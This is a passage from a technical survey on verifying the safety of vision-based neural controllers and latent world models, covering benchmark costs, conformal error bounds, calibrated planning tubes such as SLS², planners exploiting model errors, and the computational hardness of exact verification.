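Akinwande and colleagues first used simulation to search each of the 10,000 cells for a crash. They then applied forward bounds, splitting, unrolling and finally backward analysis to the remaining cells, over a horizon of 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. For the grayscale benchmark, they used the GAN released by Cai and colleagues, with the same tight limits on its noise. They settled every cell in 1,043 GPU-hours, finding 3,464 unsafe and proving 6,536 safe. Backward analysis proved more than half of the safe cells. Unrolling, which had helped Cai and colleagues so much, proved only three, and the team doesn't yet know why.

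Only the colour run uses the new renderer. In 550 GPU-hours, it proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe, together just over 80 per cent of the total. Nearly all the others have yet to be analysed. They may take longer, since on the grayscale benchmark the first 80 per cent of cells took about 160 hours and the last 20 per cent took 880, or 26 minutes per cell. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. When they used the colour GAN from the earlier work instead of their own renderer, the verification problem did not fit in their GPU's memory.

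The table sets these costs side by side. "Settled" includes cells or regions found unsafe.

| Test | Image | State variables | Steps | Cost | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at 10 Hz, GAN (Cai and colleagues) | 32 × 32 grey | 2 | no limit | 374 GPU-hours | 93% |
| Braking at 10 Hz, GAN with attention (Cai and colleagues) | 32 × 32 colour | 2 | no limit | 3,609 GPU-hours | 92% |
| Braking at 20 Hz, GAN (Akinwande and colleagues) | 32 × 32 grey | 2 | 238 | 1,043 GPU-hours | 100% |
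| Braking at 20 Hz, sun altitude (Akinwande and colleagues) | 32 × 32 colour | 2 | 238 | 550 GPU-hours | 82% |
| CartPole, no latents (Geng and colleagues) | 96 × 96 grey | 4 | 20 | 800 seconds | 92% |
| Braking, no latents (Geng and colleagues) | 96 × 96 grey | 4 | 20 | 800 seconds | 44% |

The short runs by Geng and colleagues show that the amount of computation needed does not depend on image size alone. Their images have nine times as many pixels, but their networks are small and their horizon is a twelfth as long.

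Attention makes verification much slower. Akinwande and colleagues tested three distance-estimating networks with the same renderer, the same starting block of undecided cells and 10 GPU-hours each. They verified 120 cells with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention network of about the same size, and 10, or about one an hour, with the original attention network, which has 1.73 million parameters. The original network was the most accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres compared with 38 for the other two. The colour result in the table uses a convolutional network, so the benchmark as Cai and colleagues released it remains unverified at 20 decisions a second.

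### Whether to remove the variation or name it

Both teams reject meaningless noise, but they disagree about whether a renderer should produce only one image per state. Geng and colleagues argue that a GAN's random inputs exist to produce variety, whereas verification needs the image that belongs to a particular state. Akinwande and colleagues reply that a renderer with one image per state omits the variation that makes cameras hard to verify.

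Their benchmarks explain part of the disagreement. In CartPole the state fully determines the image, so a deterministic renderer omits nothing. On a road, the same distance looks different at noon and at dusk, and a proof about one image per distance does not cover both. Narrow intervals cannot settle the disagreement, because a renderer that drew the same grey square for every state would have the narrowest intervals. For outdoor cameras, Akinwande and colleagues seem to have the better argument.

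However, their approach covers only the variation that someone has thought to model, which includes the sun's altitude but not rain or a dirty lens. The proof also lets z change freely at every step, so it covers a sun that jumps between the horizon and the zenith 20 times a second. This is sound but stricter than necessary. Treating the altitude as a state variable that never changes would rule out these jumps, but it would add a third dimension to divide into cells. Neither team has tested the other's design, so nobody has measured how much computation a physical latent adds to a proof.

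A third position is to keep the noise and specify how closely the rendered images must match real ones. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that every real image lies within a distance ε of some image that the renderer can draw for the same state. If the verifier covers all images within ε of a drawn one, it also covers every real image, so the proof holds for the real camera. Extra latents let the renderer come closer to each real image. When Ma and colleagues raised the number of latents from 2 to 64, the average error on test images fell. But the assumption must hold for even the worst image in any conditions, and an average over test images cannot establish that.

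To save effort, Ma and colleagues instead draw 2,000 starting states at random and verify each one separately against every value of the latents. If the assumption about images holds, then with 95 per cent confidence, the probability that a random starting state is safe is at least the fraction of sampled states verified as safe, minus 0.03.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids a learned image generator. It starts from a scene of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. An explicit formula turns the blobs into pixels, so a verifier can bound every pixel over a range of camera positions and angles, for scenes with up to 750,000 blobs. The hard part is deciding which blob is in front. If several could be, naive bounds let all of them contribute fully and the pixel may turn white, so the method compares blobs in pairs instead of sorting them. The bounds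 are rigorous for the reconstructed scene, but they don't account for errors in the reconstruction.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, start set propagation from a visual encoder's output instead of from a set of images. They freeze the large encoder, move the camera slightly many times, and record how far the encoder's output shifts. They then propagate the resulting low-dimensional set through only the policy that follows the encoder. This avoids the layers that need the most computation, but the starting set is estimated from sampled camera positions, so the bound on the robot's actions is statistical.

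## From the model to the real system: prediction error and its bounds

A proof about a world model covers the trajectories the model generates, and the real system follows different ones. Suppose a verifier proves that a robot's predicted position always stays at least 5 centimetres from a wall. If the predictions are never off by more than 3 centimetres, the robot is safe. Without a known error bound, the robot may hit the wall even though the proof is correct.

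The margin for a renderer and the transition loss of a finite model, covered in the last two sections, both measure errors of this kind. Latent planners add two difficulties. They feed each prediction back into the model, so errors compound, and they use these predictions, which may be wrong, to choose actions.

### How small errors compound

Let g be the learned dynamics, z(t) the encoding of the real image at step t, and ẑ(t) the model's prediction of it. Both start from the same z(0), and d(t) is the distance between them. Assume that:

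- from a true latent state, the model's next prediction is off by at most e
- g magnifies the distance between two latent states by a factor of at most L, its Lipschitz constant

The model predicts g(ẑ(t), a), and the truth is z(t+1). Comparing both with g(z(t), a), the prediction from the true state, gives

d(t+1) ≤ |g(ẑ(t), a) − g(z(t), a)| + |g(z(t), a) − z(t+1)| ≤ L·d(t) + e.

Since d(0) = 0, the error is at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two, and after T steps

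d(T) ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or eT if L = 1. With e = 0.01, the bound behaves as follows:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 |

In a latent space where each coordinate typically varies by about 1, a bound of 455 is too loose to exclude any typical state. Making the model more accurate helps little, since with L = 1.2, halving e extends the usable horizon by fewer than four steps.

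*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this type for models that predict probability distributions. *ATLAS* (2026) states the version above for the candidate plans of a latent planner. *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term L^T·d(0) for error in the starting state. With L = 1.2, this term is about 9,100 times the starting error after 50 steps.

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that L is usually above 1 when a robot pushes or grasps things. If one pusher just touches a block and another just misses it, the block ends up in different places even though the pushers started in almost the same place. The paper proposes predicting the state K steps ahead in a single pass, without feeding predictions back. This gives a better bound if the error of the long prediction grows more slowly than the sum above, but the paper acknowledges that it only replaces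 one difficulty with another, since the network now has to learn K steps of motion at once.

The formula gives a worst-case bound, and real errors often partly cancel. Its main weakness is that the bound e has to hold in every relevant state. A verifier can bound L because g is a known network, but the largest error the model could make can't be determined from a finite set of test data.

### Conformal prediction and its price

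Split conformal prediction replaces the largest possible error with a bound that holds with probability 1 − α. Engineers hold out n transitions from training and compute the model's error on each. The bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 errors and α = 5 per cent, that is the 95th smallest.

The argument requires the new error to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with 95 per cent probability. The argument does not depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution.

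The probability that the prediction error exceeds the bound at least once in a 50-step plan is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps (the "union bound"), so limiting the total to 5 per cent allows 0.1 per cent for each step. The rank k is then (n + 1) × 0.999 rounded up. With fewer than 999 samples, k is greater than n and there is no finite bound. With exactly 999, the bound equals the largest error in the data, so a single unusual transition can determine the width of the whole tube.

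Scoring whole trajectories avoids dividing the budget across time steps. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) describes the standard form, in which a trajectory's score is its largest prediction error at any step. For a 5 per cent budget, 19 calibration trajectories are enough for a finite bound, but at 50 steps each they contain 950 transitions, so the saving in data is small. The greater benefit is that the score measures compounded error directly, without a Lipschitz constant.

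In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) applied trajectory scores to a simulated car powertrain with 27 state variables over 4,000 steps, or two seconds. They trained 400 small networks, each predicting the state at one step directly from the starting state, and interpolated the other steps. They also made the error box smaller by rotating it to align with the directions in which the errors vary most. The resulting tube contains a whole trajectory with at least 95 per cent probability. But because the networks receive only the starting state, the controller has to be fixed in advance, and a planner could not use them to compare actions.

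Their guarantee also tolerates a limited difference between the calibration data and the real system. If the two distributions of scores differ by at most 4 per cent in total variation, the user takes the 9,902nd smallest of 10,000 scores instead of the 9,501st. A difference of 5 per cent would leave no finite bound. The user must know beforehand how large the difference can be, and Hashemi and colleagues assume that this is known.

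### SLS²: planning with calibrated tubes

Nath and colleagues' SLS² (safe latent space system level synthesis) is probably the most complete attempt so far to extend a safety guarantee from a latent planner to the system it controls.

Nath and colleagues use a deliberately small latent model. For the cube task, the encoder compresses each image into 12 numbers, and appending the change in each number since the previous image gives a 24-dimensional latent state. The dynamics network has two hidden layers of 512 units and is trained on five-step rollouts to limit compounding errors. On Reacher, a task of moving a two-joint arm, training on single steps instead cut the success rate of the planner without safety constraints from 83.5 to 24.5 per cent.

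Calibration turns the model's errors into ellipsoids. For an error vector e, the score is

r = eᵀΣ⁻¹e,

where Σ is a covariance matrix that records how large the errors tend to be in each direction. Conformal prediction then chooses q so that the set of errors with r ≤ q contains the next error with the required probability. This ellipsoid is long in the directions where the model is often wrong and short in the others. The cube task and a rope task use one Σ for all states, while for Reacher a network computes Σ from the state and action.

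At every step, the planner does the following:

1. It encodes the latest images.
2. It drafts a plan by model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages many sampled action sequences and gives more weight to those with a low cost.
3. It adjusts the plan and designs a feedback controller at the same time, so that the whole tube around the plan respects the constraints.
4. It carries out the first action and starts again.

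The feedback controller makes the tube grow more slowly than in the formula above. In the example with L = 1.2, suppose the controller measures the deviation d from the plan after every step and applies a correction of −0.7d. The next deviation is then at most 0.5d + 0.01, so it never exceeds 0.02, however long the horizon is. The controller can measure d because the encoder supplies a new latent state after every action.

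To design the feedback, SLS² approximates the dynamics near the plan by a linear system with matrices A and B. A prediction error at step j then shifts the state at step k by Φ(k, j)w, where w is a vector of length at most 1 and the optimiser chooses the matrices Φ along with the plan. Adding up the possible shifts gives the tube. Safety depends on a learned constraint checker, the classifier of latent states described earlier in the report. If c is its score, η its calibrated threshold and ζ(k) the planned state, the constraint is

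c(ζ(k)) ≥ η + τ(k),

where τ(k) is the most that c can fall within the tube, according to a linear approximation of c.

Nath and colleagues tested each task with 35 random combinations of start and goal. The robot had to keep a joint out of a range of angles (Reacher), keep its gripper below 9 centimetres (Cube), or lift a rope, held by two arms, over an obstacle (Rope). The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation.

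| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Same constraints, no tube | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| No tube and no in-domain constraint | 100 | 25 | 78 |
| Latent safety filter | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Penalty for leaving known safe states | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| No safety constraint | 0 | 0 | 54 |

The tube made a large difference on Cube and a clear one on Rope, and added little computation. On Reacher, SLS² and the latent filter both completed every run safely. Nath and colleagues built and tuned the filter themselves, so its result of 0 on Cube may reflect this version as much as latent filters in general. On Rope, SLS² reached the goal in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 92 per cent for the planners without a tube.

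A perfect record over 35 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 8 per cent. All the safety results come from simulation. Nath and colleagues moved a real rope with two robot arms, but they used the planner without tubes. SLS² took about 0.36 seconds to choose each action on Cube, seven times the interval between actions in the recorded data, which is acceptable only because the simulator can be paused.

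### What the theorem assumes

The theorem behind SLS² gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan, but several of its assumptions are doubtful. The proof divides δ equally among the T steps and applies conformal prediction to each. If every error falls inside its ellipsoid, the tube contains the trajectory, because the planner built the tube to cover all such errors.

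Exchangeability is the most important assumption. The calibration transitions come from the expert demonstrations that also supplied the training data. Nath and colleagues argue that the planner will encounter similar transitions, but the planner chooses actions through its own optimisation and changes course to avoid constraints that the demonstrations ignored. On Cube, the trained model tends to lift the cube high, and the constraint is meant to prevent this. If errors are larger on the low path, the calibrated ellipsoids will be too small there.

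The proof also omits linearisation error. It assumes that the controller works for the linear system with matrices A and B, but the dynamics network is nonlinear. If its second derivative is at most 2, a deviation of 0.1 from the plan adds an error of up to ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01, as much as the whole prediction error in the earlier example. The ellipsoids do not include this error, because they measure the difference between the real system and the full network. A verifier could bound it, as Shen and Chou do with the interval part of a Taylor model, but this would widen the tube. The classifier is also nonlinear, except on Cube, where it is linear and the margin τ is exact. To save time, the optimiser runs only one iteration at each step, which adds another approximation.

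For Reacher, the ellipsoid's shape depends on the state and action. The planner uses the ellipsoid at the planned state, but the theorem requires this ellipsoid to contain the one at the state the robot actually reaches. On Cube and Rope, Σ is constant, so this condition holds automatically.

The theorem leaves out the constraint checker's own error rate. If the checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of violating states, the union bound over a ten-step plan adds as much as 10 percentage points to the risk, so a 90 per cent guarantee for the tube becomes an 80 per cent guarantee of safety. This calculation also assumes that the violating states the robot might enter resemble those in the calibration images. Nath and colleagues sampled those images from across the forbidden region, whereas a planner that steers close to the region will mostly meet states near its boundary, which are harder to classify.

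Finally, the guarantee covers only one plan of five or ten steps. Nath and colleagues set the error level to 10 per cent for Reacher and Cube and 40 per cent for Rope. If these levels apply to a whole plan, a ten-step Rope plan is guaranteed only at the 60 per cent level. If they apply to each step, the union bound gives no guarantee for Rope. Even if they apply to a whole plan, Cube's level allows a 1 per cent error per step, so the union bound gives no guarantee after 100 steps. The experimental results are therefore much stronger than what the theorem implies about a full run, and they are the better reason to think the method works.

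### How planners exploit the model's mistakes

A planner that searches for low predicted costs favours plans whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose it compares 300 plans with the same true cost, and the model's error in each cost is random with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the true cost of the plan it picks will be 2.9 higher than predicted. A calibrated bound that holds for 95 per cent of these plans will almost never hold for that one. This is a further reason to doubt exchangeability, since the search selects for unusual errors.

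*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of its search. One test used the cross-entropy method with DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image encoder, to plan a path through a door between two rooms. The success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With LeWorldModel, the figure was 16 per cent on a cube task and 47 per cent on Reacher.

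Agrawal and colleagues found practically no gap between model and simulator with the cross-entropy method. They tested it with DINO-WM on a maze, where Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems, so the method's apparent robustness seems to depend on the task. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and seven of these lost at least 14 per cent of the problems they had solved.

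In the two-room task, they traced the failures to faulty data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, and the planner exploited the resulting error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's validation loss had looked normal. Retraining on corrected positions reduced the share of lost problems from 52 to 5 per cent, while limiting actions to the range of the training data reduced it only to 37 per cent. Limiting actions made no difference on the cube task, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions in a way the model mispredicted.

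SLS² uses an in-domain constraint to keep the planner away from latent states unlike any in the data. The whole tube must stay inside an ellipsoid that contains 90 per cent of the calibration states. This is sensible, but there is little evidence that it helps. In the versions without a tube, adding the constraint raised the safety rate from 25 to 31 per cent on Cube and lowered it from 78 to 69 per cent on Rope, but there were too few runs for either change to mean much.

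Tian and colleagues give a reason to expect little from in-domain constraints, which can exclude unfamiliar predictions but not false ones that resemble the training data. The model predicts that a failing plan will reach the goal, so the plan's predicted states look ordinary. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example distinguished failing plans from successful ones no better than chance.

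Their own remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small network to estimate the action that would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimates. Each prediction covers a block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. The check raised success from 39 to 76 per cent in the two-room task and from 64 to 79 per cent on the cube. Penalising disagreement among five predictors, an approach related to UNISafe, reached 61 per cent in the two-room task. Where the planner already had few such failures, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered success, from 67 to 52 per cent on one block-pushing task. Because the check only adds a penalty to the planner's score, it guarantees nothing about the plans that pass.

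Another option is to retrain the model on the planner's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues ran the planner's actions in a simulator, added the true outcomes to the training data, and repeated the process. This retraining did not improve gradient-based planning, but training on perturbed inputs did.

### Calibrating the policy that will run

The exchangeability problem is smaller for a fixed policy, because engineers can run that policy on the real system and calibrate on the results. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, do this in a method called ReCORS. It learns a dynamics network and a policy together, with a training loss that rewards small error intervals and safe predictions, and then checks them in three stages:

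1. Run the policy from random starting states and compare the real state after t steps with the model's t-step prediction. Conformal prediction gives an error bound η(t) for every t up to the horizon K.
2. Draw N new starting states. A start passes if no predicted state, widened by η(t), touches the unsafe set at any step.
3. Convert the fraction of starts that pass, p, into a lower bound on the probability of a safe run:

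(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

The square root term accounts for testing only N starts, α is the allowed probability that the error bounds fail, and δ is the risk that the sample of starts was misleading. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration trajectories, N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these settings, the bound cannot exceed 0.83 even if every start passes.

The ReCORS experiments covered seven settings, including driving, quadrotors and a navigation task with 72 observed variables. On CartPole, ReCORS provided a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of five safe reinforcement-learning algorithms had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Some of those algorithms earned more reward on other tasks, but with much weaker guarantees. Two of them matched ReCORS in the quadrotor safety tests, but mainly because the drone had learned to stay in place.

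The theorem requires the error bounds to hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state, but conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starts. The failures could be concentrated among the starts that passed. This is easy to fix. If a fraction x of starts would pass and the error bounds fail in at most a fraction α of all runs, then at least a fraction x − α of runs are safe. When nearly all starts pass, this is almost the same as x(1 − α).

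ReCORS also requires full state observations, which Ma and colleagues name as the most important open problem. If it used a latent state instead, it would need a constraint checker like the one in SLS², with the same additional error rate. The guarantee applies only to the policy used in calibration, so engineers have to recalibrate if they retrain the policy or give it a new goal.

The same problem arises when people react to the robot. In an example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a car keeps a certain distance from a pedestrian, based on data about how pedestrians walk near a car driven that way. If the car passes closer because of these data, pedestrians will behave differently and the data will no longer apply. Their method updates the policy in small stages. It calculates how far a given change in the car's controls could shift the pedestrian's path, adds that distance to the old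 safety radius, drives with the new policy, and calibrates again. The first radius must already be safe, and each stage needs at least 600 runs for 95 per cent confidence in a 5 per cent failure rate. The calculation depends on Lipschitz constants for the real dynamics and on the horizon, so the added distance is likely to grow quickly for long plans. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar correction for controllers based on barrier functions.

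### Keeping several models and discarding the wrong ones

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, avoid statistical bounds by not relying on a single model. Their agent starts with a set of candidate models, each consisting of differential equations, a rule for which actions are allowed, and a machine-checked proof that the rule keeps that model safe. At every step, the agent:

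1. takes only actions that the rules of all the remaining models allow
2. observes what happens
3. discards every model that the observation contradicts

For example, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its braking deceleration B could be 4, 6 or 8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance v²/(2B) is then 50, 33 or 25 metres. The car must keep 50 metres of clear road ahead until it has braked once and ruled out the weakest brakes, and after that it can keep a shorter distance.

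The safety theorem requires the true model to be in the starting set. Observations never contradict the true model, so the agent never discards it. Every action therefore obeys the true model's rule, and the proof attached to that model guarantees safety. The argument holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, even if its planner searches for errors in the other models. The agent can also choose actions likely to eliminate wrong models, which relaxes its restrictions sooner.

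Fulton and Platzer build the starting set with "verification-preserving model updates", which change a model and its proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the equations, makes the control rule stricter to allow for it, and amends the proof to match. In a simulated cruise-control task with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method that had one verified model. The agent also earned more reward.

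These were small systems with equations that a theorem prover could handle. The method also requires every state to have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models, and a large and varied set of models may leave no such action. With neural world models, no candidate network will match reality exactly, so the first precise observation would contradict them all. Each candidate could instead include an error bound, and the agent would discard a candidate only when an observation fell outside its bound. The theorem would then require at least one candidate whose bound always holds, which no finite amount of data can establish.

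## Why exact verification becomes intractable as horizon and dimension grow

A bound on prediction error is useful only if there is a proof about the model to extend, and exact proofs often take too long. When Shen and colleagues tried exact planning on a simplified pushing task, the solver found no plan within its time limit in 27 of 36 cases. Better software helps, but some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. ReLUs multiply the number of cases to check, and longer horizons and extra dimensions multiply it further. Faster methods compute bounds without checking every case, but these bounds are often too loose to show whether the property holds.

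### One pass through the network

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size in the worst case. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the evidence may take much longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

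Deciding whether some allowed input drives a ReLU network to an unsafe output is NP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues argued this in the Reluplex paper, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that the problem stays hard for networks with one layer and simple specifications. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a polynomial bound that an earlier argument lacked and shows that ReLUs alone are enough to make the problem hard. The evidence for a "yes" can be a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program quickly finds an unsafe input or shows that this pattern has none. The unsafe input itself can't simply serve as the evidence, because its coordinates are real numbers and might have too many digits to write down.

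To prove hardness, researchers translate a known hard problem into a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause has a form such as "A or B or not C". A particularly simple translation comes from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The value of "A" is its input a, and the value of "not C" is 1 − c. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

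- one for each of its three terms, which adds ⅔·relu(value − ½) to the output
- one for the whole clause, which subtracts relu(average value − ⅓)

| True terms in the clause | Added by the three terms | Subtracted for the clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

A clause therefore contributes ⅓ if it is satisfied and nothing if it is not. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so inputs between 0 and 1 cannot do better. With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if some assignment satisfies all of them. A verifier that could quickly check whether the output stays below m/3 would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

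Exact verification of such networks can remain hard even when their weights are slightly perturbed. Soltanalian adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, and proves that no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The proof uses formulas with m clauses, in which either every clause can be true at once or at most nine-tenths of them can. The outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it is smaller, so the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03 per cent for 64 clauses. These networks are still built to be hard, and Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not predict how long verification takes for networks trained on real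 data.

### Plans that must work in every case

Finding a plan that is safe from a whole region requires a search within a search, which makes it a different type of problem from checking a fixed policy. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies properties by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definition. Under the paper's conditions, a property with k blocks lies at level k of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and its mirror image and that most researchers believe gets harder at every level. Applied to agents, this gives:

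| Question | Form | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Can this policy reach an unsafe state? | there is a start | 1 |
| Does some fixed plan keep the agent safe from every start? | there is a plan, for every start | 2 |
| Can the agent stay safe for T steps by reacting to each disturbance? | there is an action, for every disturbance, T times over | 2T |

The levels are upper bounds, so a particular problem may be easier. In the last row, the number of blocks grows with the horizon, so no single level covers all horizons. This helps explain why most of the methods in this report check a given plan or policy and leave the search for one to a planner or training.

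### How the horizon multiplies the cases

The following world model has one latent number and two ReLUs:

next z = 2·relu(z) − 4·relu(z − ½).

As the state z goes from 0 to 1, the next state rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the graph looks like a tent. Each step stretches each half of the interval over the whole interval, so the number of straight pieces in the graph doubles with every step, reaching 2ᵀ after T steps. After 20 steps there are 1,048,576 pieces, although the model is one-dimensional and the unrolled network has only 40 ReLUs. An exact method that treats each piece separately would have to solve over a million linear programs.

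A question can be easy to answer even when the map has many linear pieces. For example, a state that starts between 0 and 1 stays there under the tent map. The triangle relaxation proves this in a single step. It bounds the next state between exactly 0 and 1, so the same bound applies at every later step. With plain interval arithmetic, the upper bound instead doubles at every step and passes one million after 20 steps.

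The pieces matter when the answer depends on which of them the system is in. The subset-sum problem, which is also NP-complete, asks whether any selection from a list of n whole numbers adds up to a given target. A ReLU model with only four state variables can encode it:

- x, whose digits record which numbers to select
- k, which counts the steps
- s, the running total
- e, which stays at 0 only if every digit so far was a clear yes or no

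At each step, the model reads the first digit of x and shifts the others forward. If the digit means "yes", it adds the kth number to s. It then increases k by 1. The model needs about n ReLUs to look up the numbers, but the state never gets larger. Suppose x can start anywhere between 0 and 1, and the state after n steps is unsafe if s equals the target and e is 0. The model can reach an unsafe state only if some selection adds up to the target, so a fast exact verifier would solve subset-sum.

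*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves the related result that verifying networks with a single input is NP-hard if their depth is unlimited. The layers in these networks can all have different weights, whereas a rollout repeats the same network. The subset-sum example shows that this repetition doesn't remove the difficulty.

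The difficulty disappears if the starting state is known exactly, because the verifier can then run the model. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) shows that deciding whether a system gets from one given point to another within a time limit takes polynomial time. The subset-sum example also depends on extreme precision. With 100 numbers, x needs about 60 decimal digits, while a single-precision number holds about seven. One latent variable in an actual world model cannot store that many choices, but dozens of variables together could.

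### What happens without a time limit

If the horizon is unlimited, some safety questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. The proofs use systems that imitate a general-purpose computer. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) showed that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map of just two variables is enough to do this.

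The two variables can store a computer's memory in their digits, one for the part to the left of the current position and one for the part to the right. To store a 7 in front of 0.3, the map divides by 10 and adds 0.7, giving 0.73. To remove the 7, the map multiplies by 10 and subtracts 7. The leading digits determine which piece of the map applies, so each piece can carry out one instruction. If the unsafe region represents the program having stopped, predicting whether the system becomes unsafe means predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

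The exact conditions differ between results:

- **Two variables.** The map divides a bounded region of the plane into polygons and applies a different linear rule, plus a constant, in each. Reachability is undecidable for this class, according to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023). For one variable and two intervals, the paper describes the problem as a longstanding open question.
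- **Recurrent networks.** Let σ replace every negative coordinate by 0 and every coordinate above 1 by 1. For some fixed matrix A of whole numbers, no algorithm can decide from which rational starting vectors the repeated step z → σ(Az) ever reaches the zero vector, as *Undecidable problems* (2012) explains. Since σ(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), a ReLU world model can compute this step exactly.

Both results assume exact arithmetic with no limit on the number of digits. A latent state of 24 single-precision numbers has at most 2⁷⁶⁸ possible values, so a deterministic model must eventually repeat a state. A computer could in principle check every state, but there are far too many to check in practice. The question is also decidable for any fixed horizon, because a verifier can unroll the model and solve the resulting constraints.

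Undecidability also limits barrier functions. Alavi and colleagues cite a standard result that every safe system has a barrier certificate, but a computer cannot always recognise one. If it could, a program could determine whether any system is safe by alternating between simulating the system from its known start and testing candidate certificates, until it found either an unsafe state or a valid certificate. No program can do this for every system. A verifier for unlimited horizons can therefore prove many individual systems safe, but it will always fail on some safe systems.

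### How extra dimensions multiply the cells

A grid with ten cells along each axis has 100 cells in two dimensions, a million in six and 10²⁶ in 26. For LeWorldModel's 192-dimensional latent state, it would have 10¹⁹². In *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) give this growth as a reason to build their graph in a compressed space. Compression avoids the exponential growth only for systems with fewer independent variables than measured dimensions, such as the paper's 26-dimensional robot, which has two independent variables.

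Exact verification takes a lot of computation even for small systems. On the braking problem, which has two state variables, Akinwande and colleagues used 1,043 GPU-hours for a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Their procedure divides each axis into the same number of parts, so adding two state variables at the same resolution would give 100 million cells. If each cell took the same amount of time, the computation would take about 10 million GPU-hours, or 1,200 years on one GPU.

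Splitting only where the bounds are loose uses far fewer cells than a uniform grid, but the worst case is still exponential. In *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022), the verifier evaluates the network at the centre of each box and subtracts the most that the output could fall between the centre and a corner:

lower bound = value at the centre − (L/2) × length of the box's diagonal,

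where L is a Lipschitz constant for the output. To bound the minimum to within ε, it is enough to split until every remaining diagonal is at most 2ε/L. If L = 1 and ε = 0.1, cutting a cube with sides of length 1 into equal boxes of that size takes 64 boxes in two dimensions, about 5 million in six and about 6 × 10³⁶ in 26. The verifier can discard a box as soon as its bound shows that it cannot contain the minimum, so it rarely needs them all.

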